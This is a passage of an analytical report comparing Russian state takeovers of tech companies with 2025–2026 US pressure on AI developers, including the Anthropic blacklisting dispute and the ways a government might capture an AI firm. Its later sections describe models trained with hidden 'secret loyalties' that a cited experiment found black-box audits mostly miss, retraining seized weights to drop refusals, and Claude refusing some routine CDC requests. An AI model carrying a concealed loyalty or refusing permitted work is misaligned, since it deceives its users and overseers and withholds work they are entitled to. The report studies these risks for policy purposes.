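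VKontakte belongs to the older period and Yandex's sale to the newer one, so Russia may now have a template that it lacked in 2013. Some of the elite still disagree with it. The Carnegie Endowment reported in 2024 that Gref had complained that the prosecutor general was undermining property rights.

### Oleg Tinkov's nine days

The case of the banker Oleg Tinkov shows how quickly an owner could lose his company even before the new procedure. On April 19, 2022, he called the invasion of Ukraine a "massacre" on Instagram. He says that the next day the Kremlin told senior executives of Tinkoff Bank to cut ties with him (The Moscow Times, 2022). By his account, he had to sell his stake and let the bank drop his name, or the state would nationalize the bank (Fortune, 2025). Within a week, a firm linked to Vladimir Potanin offered to buy. On April 28, Potanin's company Interros announced that it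 was acquiring Tinkov's 35% of TCS Group, the bank's parent, with the central bank's approval.

Tinkov compared himself to a hostage who has to take whatever he is offered, and said he got 3% of what the stake was worth. The news agency RBK estimated the deal at about $2.4 billion, according to BM.GE's *Russian Tycoon Tinkov, Who Criticized War In Ukraine, Sells Company Stake* (2022). These figures can't both be right about the price, because the stake would then have been worth $80 billion, and a third of a Russian bank was never worth close to that. RBK probably calculated the market value of the shares rather than what Potanin paid, which neither man has published.

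The account of the threat comes from Tinkov himself. He had other reasons to sell, since Britain had sanctioned him and TCS shares had plummeted since the invasion (Reuters, 2022). But few owners would choose to sell a third of a bank in nine days, and the bank's announcement within days of his post that it would drop his name also fits his story.

The sale was fast in large part because Tinkov owned a bank. A bank needs a license and can fail within days if its depositors panic, so he could not have spent years bargaining as Volozh did. The bank's parent, TCS Group, was based in Cyprus, but this helped him no more than the Dutch parent helped Yandex's shareholders. Potanin was also already making acquisitions. He had just bought Rosbank from the French bank Société Générale, and his company also bought a payment processor, according to BloombergQuint's *Richest Russian Buys Out 'Grateful'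 Oleg Tinkov in Deal Spree*.

### Telegram

The Russian state failed to take over Telegram, although it tried hard to make the company obey. After Durov refused to give the FSB encryption keys, Russia ordered Telegram blocked in April 2018. Thousands protested in Moscow, FPRI (2018) reported. According to Kononov, Durov believed he had no keys to give because users' devices generate them. That is true of secret chats but not of ordinary ones, which Telegram can read, so the FSB had something to gain from the company's cooperation.

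The block didn't work. Telegram reportedly disguised its traffic as traffic to other large services, and Russia's Foreign Ministry kept posting on the app. The authorities lifted the block in June 2020, saying Telegram had agreed to help fight terrorism and extremism. Soldatov and Borogan, writing for CEPA, said they did not know whether Durov had made a deal with the FSB. The block may therefore have ended partly through a settlement, but nobody has published its terms.

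Russia's second attempt to restrict Telegram has gone better for the state. It restricted calls in August 2025 and began slowing down the whole app in February 2026. According to the Warsaw think tank OSW (2026), only 5% of users could reach Telegram in the first ten days of April without a VPN, a tool for getting around blocks. Durov said that 65 million Russians still used it every day through VPNs, Meduza (2026) reported. His figure is probably too high, since Russia.Post put VPN users at roughly 20% of Russians, or about 30 million people.

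Telegram's daily reach fell by half from January to May, according to BFM.ru's *Охваты Telegram и WhatsApp падают, а Instagram и Discord — растут* (2026). In July, VK's Max overtook Telegram as Russia's largest messenger by monthly reach, according to Vedomosti's *Max стал крупнейшим мессенджером по месячному охвату в России* (2026). But people still use Telegram. In September, Telegram and Max together carried 692 million of the 1.42 billion posts that Russians published on social media, according to Sergeeva's *Max и Telegram стали крупнейшими источниками публикаций в соцмедиа* (2026). In October, CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp\* рвануло вверх* (2026) reported that WhatsApp's Russian audience was growing for the first time since the blocks, and that Telegram was keeping pace.

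The state has done much less damage to Durov's ownership of Telegram. In July 2026 the FSB charged him with aiding terrorism, which carries up to life in prison, and put him on an international wanted list. He still owns Telegram and lives in Dubai, where the company has its headquarters (Litvinova, 2026, *Russia charges Telegram founder Pavel Durov with aiding terrorism*).

At VKontakte, police could search the headquarters, prosecutors could threaten to cut off most of the company's users, and a shareholder friendly to the government could outvote the founder, Durov, once he had sold his stake. None of this was possible at Telegram. Durov owned the company, so no other shareholder could sell control. Russia had to filter traffic on its own networks, which suggests it had no important servers to seize. A Moscow court did fine Telegram 35 million rubles ($431,000) in March 2026, according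 to The Moscow Times, but Telegram had taken in more than $1 billion in 2024.

Distance is only a partial explanation, though. Russian journalists found that Durov went back to Russia more than 50 times between 2015 and 2021, so the authorities probably had chances to arrest him. Either they did not want to arrest him at the time, or they expected to get more by negotiating. A foreign base also protects an owner only from governments whose territory he avoids. French police arrested Durov near Paris in August 2024 over crime on Telegram.

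The two attempts to block Telegram had different outcomes partly because VK, the company Durov had lost, gave the state a replacement. In 2018 a successful block would have left millions of people looking for another messenger, very possibly another foreign one. By 2026 officials were moving school and neighborhood chats to VK's messenger, Max, so control of VK made it easier to block Telegram.

### The conditions behind the takeovers

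Every successful takeover depended on courts that did not protect owners. Durov, UCP and Mail.ru took their dispute to courts in New York, London and the British Virgin Islands, even though the business was in Russia. *The battle for property* (2018), an article on business and the state in Russia, describes how companies came to rely on foreign courts in the 2000s, and how the country's isolation later made this harder. Owners then had almost no protection except displays of loyalty.

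Russian entrepreneurs can lose their businesses after being charged with a crime, even if they are never convicted. Putin said in 2015 that 83% of entrepreneurs who had faced criminal charges the year before had lost all or part of their business, although only 15% of cases ended in a conviction. *Property rights in Russia after 2009* treats these numbers with caution, but the traffic case against Durov had a similar result. It ended in a minor charge and left him owing his main shareholder a favor.

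Yandex is a partial exception, because a ruling by Russia's Constitutional Court had stopped an early bill to cap foreign ownership. By 2025 the same court had effectively removed the time limit on challenging 1990s privatizations, which gave prosecutors a reason to pursue almost any large company.

The state also needed a friendly buyer with money. Mail.ru could borrow from Gazprombank to buy UCP's stake in VKontakte, and Potanin was ready to buy Tinkov's stake in his bank within a week of Tinkov's post. But Yandex's sale stalled in 2023 because sanctions ruled out the buyers the Kremlin preferred.

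Telegram is the main evidence that assets and people had to be within the state's reach. Yandex shows that those people did not have to include the founder. Volozh lived in Israel, but most of his engineers were in Russia, and by his account he kept quiet about the war for their sake. Living abroad can even put an owner's company in Russia at greater risk. In an interview with Russia.Post, Yakovlev said that since 2023 prosecutors had been using owners' residence outside Russia as a reason to seize companies. The owner of the chemical company Metafrax, for example, lived in the United States, and his company went to associates of Putin's friends the Rotenbergs.

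Only Yandex's sale depended on a law that set the price. UCP got a good price for its VKontakte shares, and Tinkov lost most of the value of his without any rule requiring it. The mandatory exit discount lowers the price as a personal threat can, but it applies to every seller from an "unfriendly" country, so no official has to threaten anyone in particular. It may also make the buyers loyal to the government. Yakovlev predicts in IStories that businessmen who get seized companies for a third or half of their value will support the government to the end, because they would lose the companies if it fell. Yandex's new owners also paid about half price, so the same reasoning would apply to them.

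## 2025 to 2026: government pressure on AI developers

By December 2026 the United States government had not taken any leading developer of large general-purpose AI models from its owners. But it had blacklisted one developer for refusing its contract terms, and President Donald Trump had said he might take shares in two. His administration had also made political neutrality a condition of selling AI models to federal agencies. Some of these steps resemble what Russian officials did to VKontakte and Yandex, while others are closer to ordinary purchasing and regulation.

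### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic, a San Francisco company, develops the Claude models. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy set rules for what customers could do with Claude. The version for the military was looser than the public one and allowed offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

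The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the fullest account of what happened next. Judge Rita Lin relied mainly on facts that neither side disputed. In the fall of 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording in every contract for AI services, so the demand applied to Anthropic's competitors too.

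Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own. He also thought that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Hegseth called these concerns understandable but said no supplier could hold a veto over the department. One of his deputies, Emil Michael, later declared that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception. If Michael remembered the conversation correctly, the department had a reasonable objection, because a commander cannot wait for a supplier's permission.

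Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, concluded from the two men's emails that they were fighting over guardrails, not access. The department already had access to Claude and was not asking for Anthropic's users' data. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The restrictions were only promises in a contract, and Anthropic might never have learned if the department had broken them. In 2019, by contrast, the FSB had to ask Yandex for encryption keys because Yandex held them.

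### The threats and the blacklisting

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and stop the department's partners and other agencies from working with it. Alternatively, the department might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. That 1950 law lets the president direct private companies' production for national defense. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

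Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the military and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was not helpful during the phase-out. Hegseth then announced the designation. He also barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", and said the department would move to "a better and more patriotic service".

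Officials typically reserve the supply chain risk designation for companies from countries that the United States regards as adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). The legal publication Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use. Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic was broader than the designation. Under it, a company that sold boots to the Army could not have used Claude for its payroll. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if they took effect.

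The department wrote its justification after Hegseth's announcement. Michael's four-page memo is dated Monday, March 2, one business day later, and the formal designation came on March 3. Michael listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Yet on March 4 he sent Amodei new contract language and commented, "I think we are very close here."

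### Two courts, two answers

The department had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company filed two cases on March 9. The table compares the cases, based on Lin's order and the case history in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 provision on sensitive military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
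| Other measures at issue | Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors | None |
| Early ruling | Suspended the measures in March | Refused in April to suspend the designation |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, August 27 | For the department, 2 to 1, September 25 |

Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns an adversary's sabotage or subversion of a system. The department had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not do this, the department then argued that the company might "poison" a future version. But the department and its cloud providers test every new model before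 using it, and Lin saw no evidence that such sabotage was likely. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court was more willing to trust the department. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority thought Claude could be unreliable in military operations because of its built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute. It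 also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

One incident gives the majority's concern some support. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and the record contains no sign that the agency suspected malice. But a refusal that only annoys a health agency could lead to deaths in a military operation.

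Even so, the majority's reasons justify dropping a supplier more than they justify treating it as a possible saboteur. Anthropic had announced its restrictions openly and offered to help the department switch to another company. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar point in her dissent, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The two rulings leave Anthropic partly blacklisted. The department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling blocks Trump's government-wide order and Hegseth's wider ban on contractors. Her ruling was still in effect in late September, although Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The department planned to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised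 to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the September decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018.

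### How far the dispute resembles the Russian cases

Lin inferred the government's motive from its timing, much as the European judges had in the NTV case. She noticed that officials had worked with Anthropic for years without finding a supply chain risk, then found one within days of the company's refusal. In both cases officials used a power meant for another purpose to gain an advantage in a negotiation, though the appeals court disagreed in Anthropic's case.

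American officials also contradicted one another, as Russian ones had over Yandex in 2019. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the blacklist, Anthropic and White House officials discussed working together on Anthropic's new model, Mythos. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. In September a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). When officials disagree, a company can look for allies inside the government, as Yandex did for years.

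The biggest difference from the Russian cases is in what the government wanted, since nobody in the American record asked Anthropic's owners to sell or its chief executive to resign. The company lost a large customer by refusing, and could have lost many more, but it stayed independent. By this report's definition, the dispute was therefore coercion but not capture.

Using the Defense Production Act would have brought the government closer to capturing Anthropic. Officials could have overruled the company on how the military used Claude without changing the company's ownership. But unless they extended the order to other customers or to Anthropic's management, they would have controlled only the military's use of Claude, not the company. The department never carried out its threat to use the Act.

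### Government shares in AI companies

In June 2026 and again that fall, Trump talked about the government taking stakes in AI companies. In an interview with TIME published on October 1, he ruled out nationalizing the leading developers. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in the chipmaker Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). In July, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had reportedly offered a 5% stake for a public fund. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

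Such a stake would no longer be unusual. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) reported that the US government had bought stakes in 40 companies in a little over a year, beginning with Intel in August 2025. The government received 433 million Intel shares, or 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion. Much of that money was grants that Intel had been promised but not yet paid. The deal made the government Intel's largest shareholder.

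Intel's case resembles Yandex's more closely than any AI developer's does. About two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. Tan met Trump, kept his job and agreed to give the government a stake. This sequence suggests that Trump's demand put pressure on Intel, although the company also badly needed money and political support. Intel said the government would have no board seat and would vote with the directors on most matters, so the stake gave officials little formal control.

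Supporters of government stakes argue that the public should share in the gains from companies it has helped build. AI strengthens this argument because a few developers might earn enormous profits while other people lose their jobs. The idea appeals to some politicians on both the left and the right. Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, supported taking shares in chipmakers in return for grants. Trump likes the returns and told TIME that the Intel stake had made the government about "$60 billion". A profit that large would mean Intel's shares had risen almost eightfold from the roughly $20.50 each the government paid.

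Klaassen objects that these purchases are bids for control with no plan for selling the shares later, unlike past bailouts, which were rescues. A stake also gives the government a conflict of interest, because it regulates AI companies and buys from them. If it owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, every large contract it gave OpenAI would tend to raise the value of its own shares. Officials would have a financial reason to favor OpenAI, even if nobody told them to. A fund that held small stakes in many developers would reduce this problem, though the government would still profit from regulating the whole industry lightly.

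OpenAI's reported offer resembles the golden share that Yandex designed in 2009, because both companies proposed a concession before the state imposed one. The golden share could block a large buyer despite being worth almost nothing, while an ordinary 5% holding could be worth billions of dollars but would carry no such power. Any extra rights attached to a stake, such as a board seat or a veto over sales, therefore matter most. A public fund without them would share in OpenAI's profits but have little say in how the company is run.

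Concessions can also grow, as Yandex's did when the state obtained a stronger golden share in 2019. A contract that permanently fixed the government's rights would make them harder to expand, but officials could still ask for new ones.

### Neutrality rules and the White House Accord

In July 2025 Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows agencies to buy large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, only if the models are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because the developer broke these rules, the developer may have to pay for removing the model. The White House budget office issued detailed guidance that December.

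Read literally, the order requires neutrality rather than loyalty, and a model that flattered the president would violate it. A government has good reason not to want a partisan chatbot answering its employees' questions. The order covers only what the government buys, so developers can sell other versions to the public. They can comply partly by disclosing the instructions and tests they use to shape a model's answers.

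Under the order, agencies that answer to the president judge whether a model is neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out of models but names no conservative one. An official who disliked an accurate answer about an election could call it biased. Developers might then make their models more cautious about politics for everyone, because training and testing separate versions costs money. Yandex became similarly cautious after the 2016 law on news aggregators, but that law applied to what the public read, while the American order has no direct force outside government contracts.

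The Anthropic dispute is better evidence of a demand for loyalty than the neutrality order. Hegseth wanted a "more patriotic" supplier, Trump attacked the company's politics, and Michael counted its dealings with the press as part of the security risk. In an internal memo written just after the blacklisting and leaked in March, Amodei told employees that the administration disfavored Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump, though this was his own interpretation. But the department was ready to sign a contract with Anthropic if they could agree on its terms. Officials most likely wanted the clause first and became more hostile when Anthropic argued its case in public. None of them is known to have asked for anything like the promise in Gusinsky's contract not to discredit state institutions.

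The label fits the White House Accord on Super Intelligence even less well. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on September 29, 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. According to Reuters, the White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

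A company could do all of this and still regularly criticize the president. The auditors also have much less power than Yandex's Public Interest Foundation had. Independent audits could even make a company harder to take over quietly, if the auditors reported unusual changes in who controlled its models.

It is less clear how voluntary the commitments were. The accord came four days after Anthropic lost its case in the appeals court and two days after Amodei had dinner with Trump. A company in that position might sign something it disliked in order to improve relations with the government. But Anthropic has long campaigned for AI safety rules and may have wanted these anyway.

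### China

The Chinese government has gone further than the American one in acquiring formal influence over technology companies. It uses "special management shares", small stakes with unusual rights. Reuters reported that in 2021 a state-backed company took 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops AI models, and got one of the subsidiary's three board seats. The American government owns a far larger share of Intel but has no board seat. The ByteDance stake resembles Yandex's 2019 settlement more than the Intel stake does, because a state-approved director can learn of a decision, and object to it, before the company acts.

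China also tries to keep AI experts within reach. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. Officials worried that the travelers might reveal confidential information or that American authorities might detain them. The fear of detention has a precedent, since Canada arrested a senior Huawei executive at America's request in 2018. But the advice also makes it harder for a founder to start again abroad, as Durov did.

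A third method is to review sales of companies to foreigners. Manus, which makes AI agents, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. After the American company Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exports and overseas investment. Many governments, including the American one, review sales of sensitive technology, so the review alone does not amount to capture. But it shows that moving a headquarters may not free a company from its home government, as Yandex's owners found even though its parent company was Dutch.

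Chinese officials have had less need than Russian ones to improvise pressure. They got a board seat at a ByteDance subsidiary by taking a small stake in it, so they did not have to find a loyal buyer for the whole business.

### What protects American companies

Anthropic had protections that Durov and Volozh mostly lacked, and the courts were the most important. Lin suspended the government's measures within three weeks of the lawsuit, before most of the threatened losses could occur. Gusinsky won his case in the European Court only after he had lost NTV. Russia's Constitutional Court once helped Yandex, but neither Russian case had anything comparable to a domestic judge ordering the security establishment to stop punishing a company during the dispute.

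The lawsuits also forced the government to defend its decision, so outsiders can read the emails between Amodei and Michael and compare their dates with those on the official documents. In Durov's case, journalists still depend on what the participants choose to say. American news organizations reported the negotiations as they happened, and the company could answer its accusers in public. Publicity helped Yandex too in 2019, but the Russian press has far less freedom now.

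Many people outside Anthropic openly supported it. The Clearinghouse's list of court filings includes briefs on the company's side from retired military officers, 149 former judges, several technology industry associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google, competitors that stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. These supporters could take its side without much fear that the police would search their offices.

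Elections limit how long a hostile government can pressure a developer. Trump's party lost both houses of Congress in November 2026, so his opponents will be able to hold hearings from January 2027, and his term ends in January 2029. A developer can therefore hope to outlast an administration, whereas Putin was still in power when Yandex's owners sold.

Finally, Anthropic has other customers, and its shareholders can look for buyers without asking the president to approve them. Competition between developers also gives the government less reason to seize one, because it can buy a similar model elsewhere. But competition gives a developer less bargaining power if it wants to keep its usage policy. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. If each developer knows that a rival will accept the terms it refuses, the government can get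 most of what it wants without owning a developer.

These protections are weakest when the government invokes national security, especially in wartime. Russian prosecutors have used the same justification for their seizures since 2023. American judges can still reject it, as Lin did, but the appeals court accepted the department's fears about what Anthropic might do even though the company had not sabotaged anything. If that decision stands, a developer's refusal of a military contract may be used as evidence against it.

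## How a takeover of an AI developer would proceed

No government had taken over a leading AI developer by December 2026, so any account of how one would do it is partly guesswork. The Russian cases show which tools a government might use. But an AI developer's assets differ from those of a social network or a search engine, so some of these tools would work better against it and others much worse.

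### What there is to take

VKontakte's users had friends on the site, which gave them a reason to stay after Durov left. An AI developer has a weaker hold on its customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that Anthropic owes billions for computing while its customers can leave at any time. (An S-1 is the document a company files before it first sells shares to the American public.) A new owner who made Claude noticeably worse or noticeably political could lose the revenue that made the company worth taking.

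The developer's main product is its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They fit in a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. A government could therefore take a copy and leave the company with everything it had before. The copy would soon lose much of its commercial value. The programmer Willison (2026) posted an argument that developers recoup a significant part of a model's cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up. Schneier and Sanders (2026) also write in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that leading models lose their value within months. But an old model can still sort intercepted messages as well as when it was new, so outdated weights may be worth more to a security service than to a business.

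Computing capacity stays in one place, and a developer needs enormous amounts of it to serve customers and train the next model. Yandex had its own data centers, but Anthropic mostly rents, so a government that seized Anthropic's property would get many contracts and little hardware. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Its main suppliers are Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX.

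Researchers can resign, taking a lot of unwritten knowledge with them. The blogger jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, treats this tacit knowledge as one of the main issues in any attempt to nationalize a developer.

Users' conversations are another asset. They can reveal more than a search history because people tell chatbots what they want and why, and companies paste in contracts and code.

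Finally, whoever controls the developer decides how the model behaves, including what it refuses to discuss and how it describes a politician. Yandex ranked articles that other people had written, so a reader could see which outlets were missing. Omissions are harder to notice in a chatbot's answers, because it writes them itself and each user sees them in private.

### Demands for conversations and weights

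A security service could demand one person's chat logs much as the FSB requested data on Navalny's donors. Everyone's logs would be far more useful to it now than in 2011, because a language model can read millions of conversations and pick out people planning a protest. The developer's usage policy might forbid customers to do this, but it would not bind a government that had the logs and its own model.

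The closest Russian parallel to a government demanding a model's weights is the FSB's request for Yandex's encryption keys. In both cases, one handover replaces many separate requests. A government with the weights on its own computers could retrain the model to stop refusing instructions, and the developer would not see what the government was doing.

The owners would still run the company and sell the same product to everyone else, so this would not be capture. But the government would have much of what it might have wanted from a takeover, at least until the model fell behind newer ones. It would then have to ask for the next version, which would give the developer some bargaining power. Yandex would have lost that power by handing over its encryption keys.

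### Control without buying the company

A government can get a golden share in return for an approval a company needs. The Trump administration took one in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting a Japanese firm buy the company, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. Trump used it within months, after U.S. Steel announced that it would pause production at an Illinois plant. Cato Institute's *Uncle Sam Shareholder* noted that the company had intended to keep paying the workers there. Trump's use of the share reached further into the running of a business than Sberbank's golden share in Yandex did. At an AI developer, a similar share might let officials delay a model's release or veto a change of cloud provider.

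A government could also target whoever appoints the board. At OpenAI, a nonprofit with 26% of the stock appoints every director. Anthropic divides this power among several groups. The table shows the structure it planned for its stock market listing, as described in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

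| Class of share | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F (a single share) | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
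| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

Nobody could win control of this company on the stock market, because Class A holders cannot outvote the founders and the Class F share cannot be diluted. But a few people hold the power, and a government could pressure them one by one. Four of the seven founders can decide how to vote the Class F share. If no four agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so a government could give outside investors the decision just by dividing the founders.

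The Class F share disappears if the number of founders at Anthropic stays below three for 90 days. Five departures would therefore be enough, whether the founders left because of criminal charges, threats or ordinary disagreements. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Driving out founders would then give control of the company to at most five trustees.

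Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company, so nobody can buy them out, but they would also lose no fortune by giving in. The four in office in October 2026 included Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the head of a national security think tank. A government could hardly remove such well-known people quietly. But it could threaten the careers that trustees have elsewhere, and Russian officials often found that kind of pressure easier than a purchase.

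### Loyalty through training

A new owner of a television channel has to replace or frighten journalists, and any of them can resign on air. An AI developer writes instructions for how its model should behave and trains the model on examples of good answers. With one change to those instructions and another round of training, a new owner could change how the model behaves in every user's conversations at once.

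Few people would need to take part in a takeover. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how developers use their own models internally, argues that a small group with highly advanced AI might carry out a coup without the many conspirators traditionally needed. That scenario is hypothetical, but the argument is also relevant to company takeovers. Soldiers who refuse to fire and editors who refuse to drop a story have often limited what a government could do, but a model trained to comply would not provide this check.

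A loyalty requirement might also be secret. A model has a secret loyalty if its training makes it favor a particular person or organization in some situations and behave normally in all others. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers built such models at three sizes and then tried to find the loyalties with black-box audits, which test a model's answers without looking inside it. The auditors had five levels of access and help. They did better when they knew whom the model was trained to favor, but still missed most of the loyalties. Checks of the training data reliably identified the planted examples.

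The experiment used test models and does not show that any developer has trained a hidden loyalty into a product. It does suggest that employees who can see the training data are more likely to find one than outsiders, who see only the model's answers. A new owner who wanted to hide such a loyalty would therefore care a great deal about who those employees were.

Staff vetting would then be part of the takeover. A government could begin with nationality, since it usually has a respectable reason to do so. In June 2026 an American export control order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from two of the company's models, according to the company's statement in Marginal Revolution's *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium* (2026). The order concerned national security, not anyone's politics. But a company that already has to screen its researchers by nationality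 could use the same system to screen them by other criteria.

### Buying after the price has fallen

Government pressure can make a company cheaper to take over. Suppose an AI developer with one vote per share is worth $100 billion, so a 51% stake would cost $51 billion. If the government then bans its agencies from using the firm's models and opens several investigations, and the firm's value drops to $60 billion, the same stake would cost $30.6 billion.

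The government has saved $20.4 billion. If it lifts the measures after the purchase and the firm recovers its old value, the government's shares will again be worth $51 billion. Shareholders who kept their shares will also recover their losses, but those who sold will not. Russia achieved a similar result more openly at Yandex by requiring departing owners to sell at a discount.

Real prices would be harder to predict. Investors who guessed the government's plans might sell early and push the price below $60 billion, or they might hold on because they expected the measures to end.

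*Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) describes a way for the government to get a discount without damaging the company first. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets the government take private property, including shares, if it pays "just compensation". At the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was seeking, 51% of the company would cost $714 billion. The government could instead take only the Class F and Class T shares, which together control Anthropic but carry no claim on its profits, so every investor would keep the same economic stake.

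Porcaro thinks a court would award more than zero for the two shares, because control is worth something, but perhaps far less than $1.4 trillion. American courts generally measure compensation by what the owner lost rather than what the government gained. This favors a smaller award, since neither the founders' company nor the trust would lose any dividends. Other shareholders might also struggle to claim compensation. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put its mission ahead of profit, and it has warned investors that the trust may act against their financial interests.

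The price is very hard to predict because nobody trades shares like these. If a court valued control at only a tenth of the company, the shares would cost $140 billion.

Porcaro admits that judges might be skeptical of such a novel seizure, and doesn't expect one soon. Shareholders would sue. A president who acted alone would also have to get around a 1952 Supreme Court decision against President Harry Truman, who had seized steel mills without approval from Congress.

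### What the law of compensation would allow

Under American law, a court setting compensation for a federal taking is supposed to ignore any rise or fall in value that the government's own project caused. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this principle in *United States v. Reynolds* (1970), a dispute over land for recreational facilities beside a reservoir. If a court attributed the invented firm's entire loss of value to the planned takeover, the government would owe $51 billion for its 51%, and the hostile measures would not have lowered the price.

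The rule is weaker than it sounds. The test is whether the property was probably part of the project "from the time the Government was committed to it", a phrase the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon quoted from earlier cases in *United States v. Eastman* (1981). Officials could say that they had blacklisted an AI developer over a contract dispute and only later thought of buying it. The owners would then have to show that a takeover had been the plan all along. They might be able to if they got the officials' emails, as Anthropic did in its lawsuit, but careful officials would not put the plan in writing.

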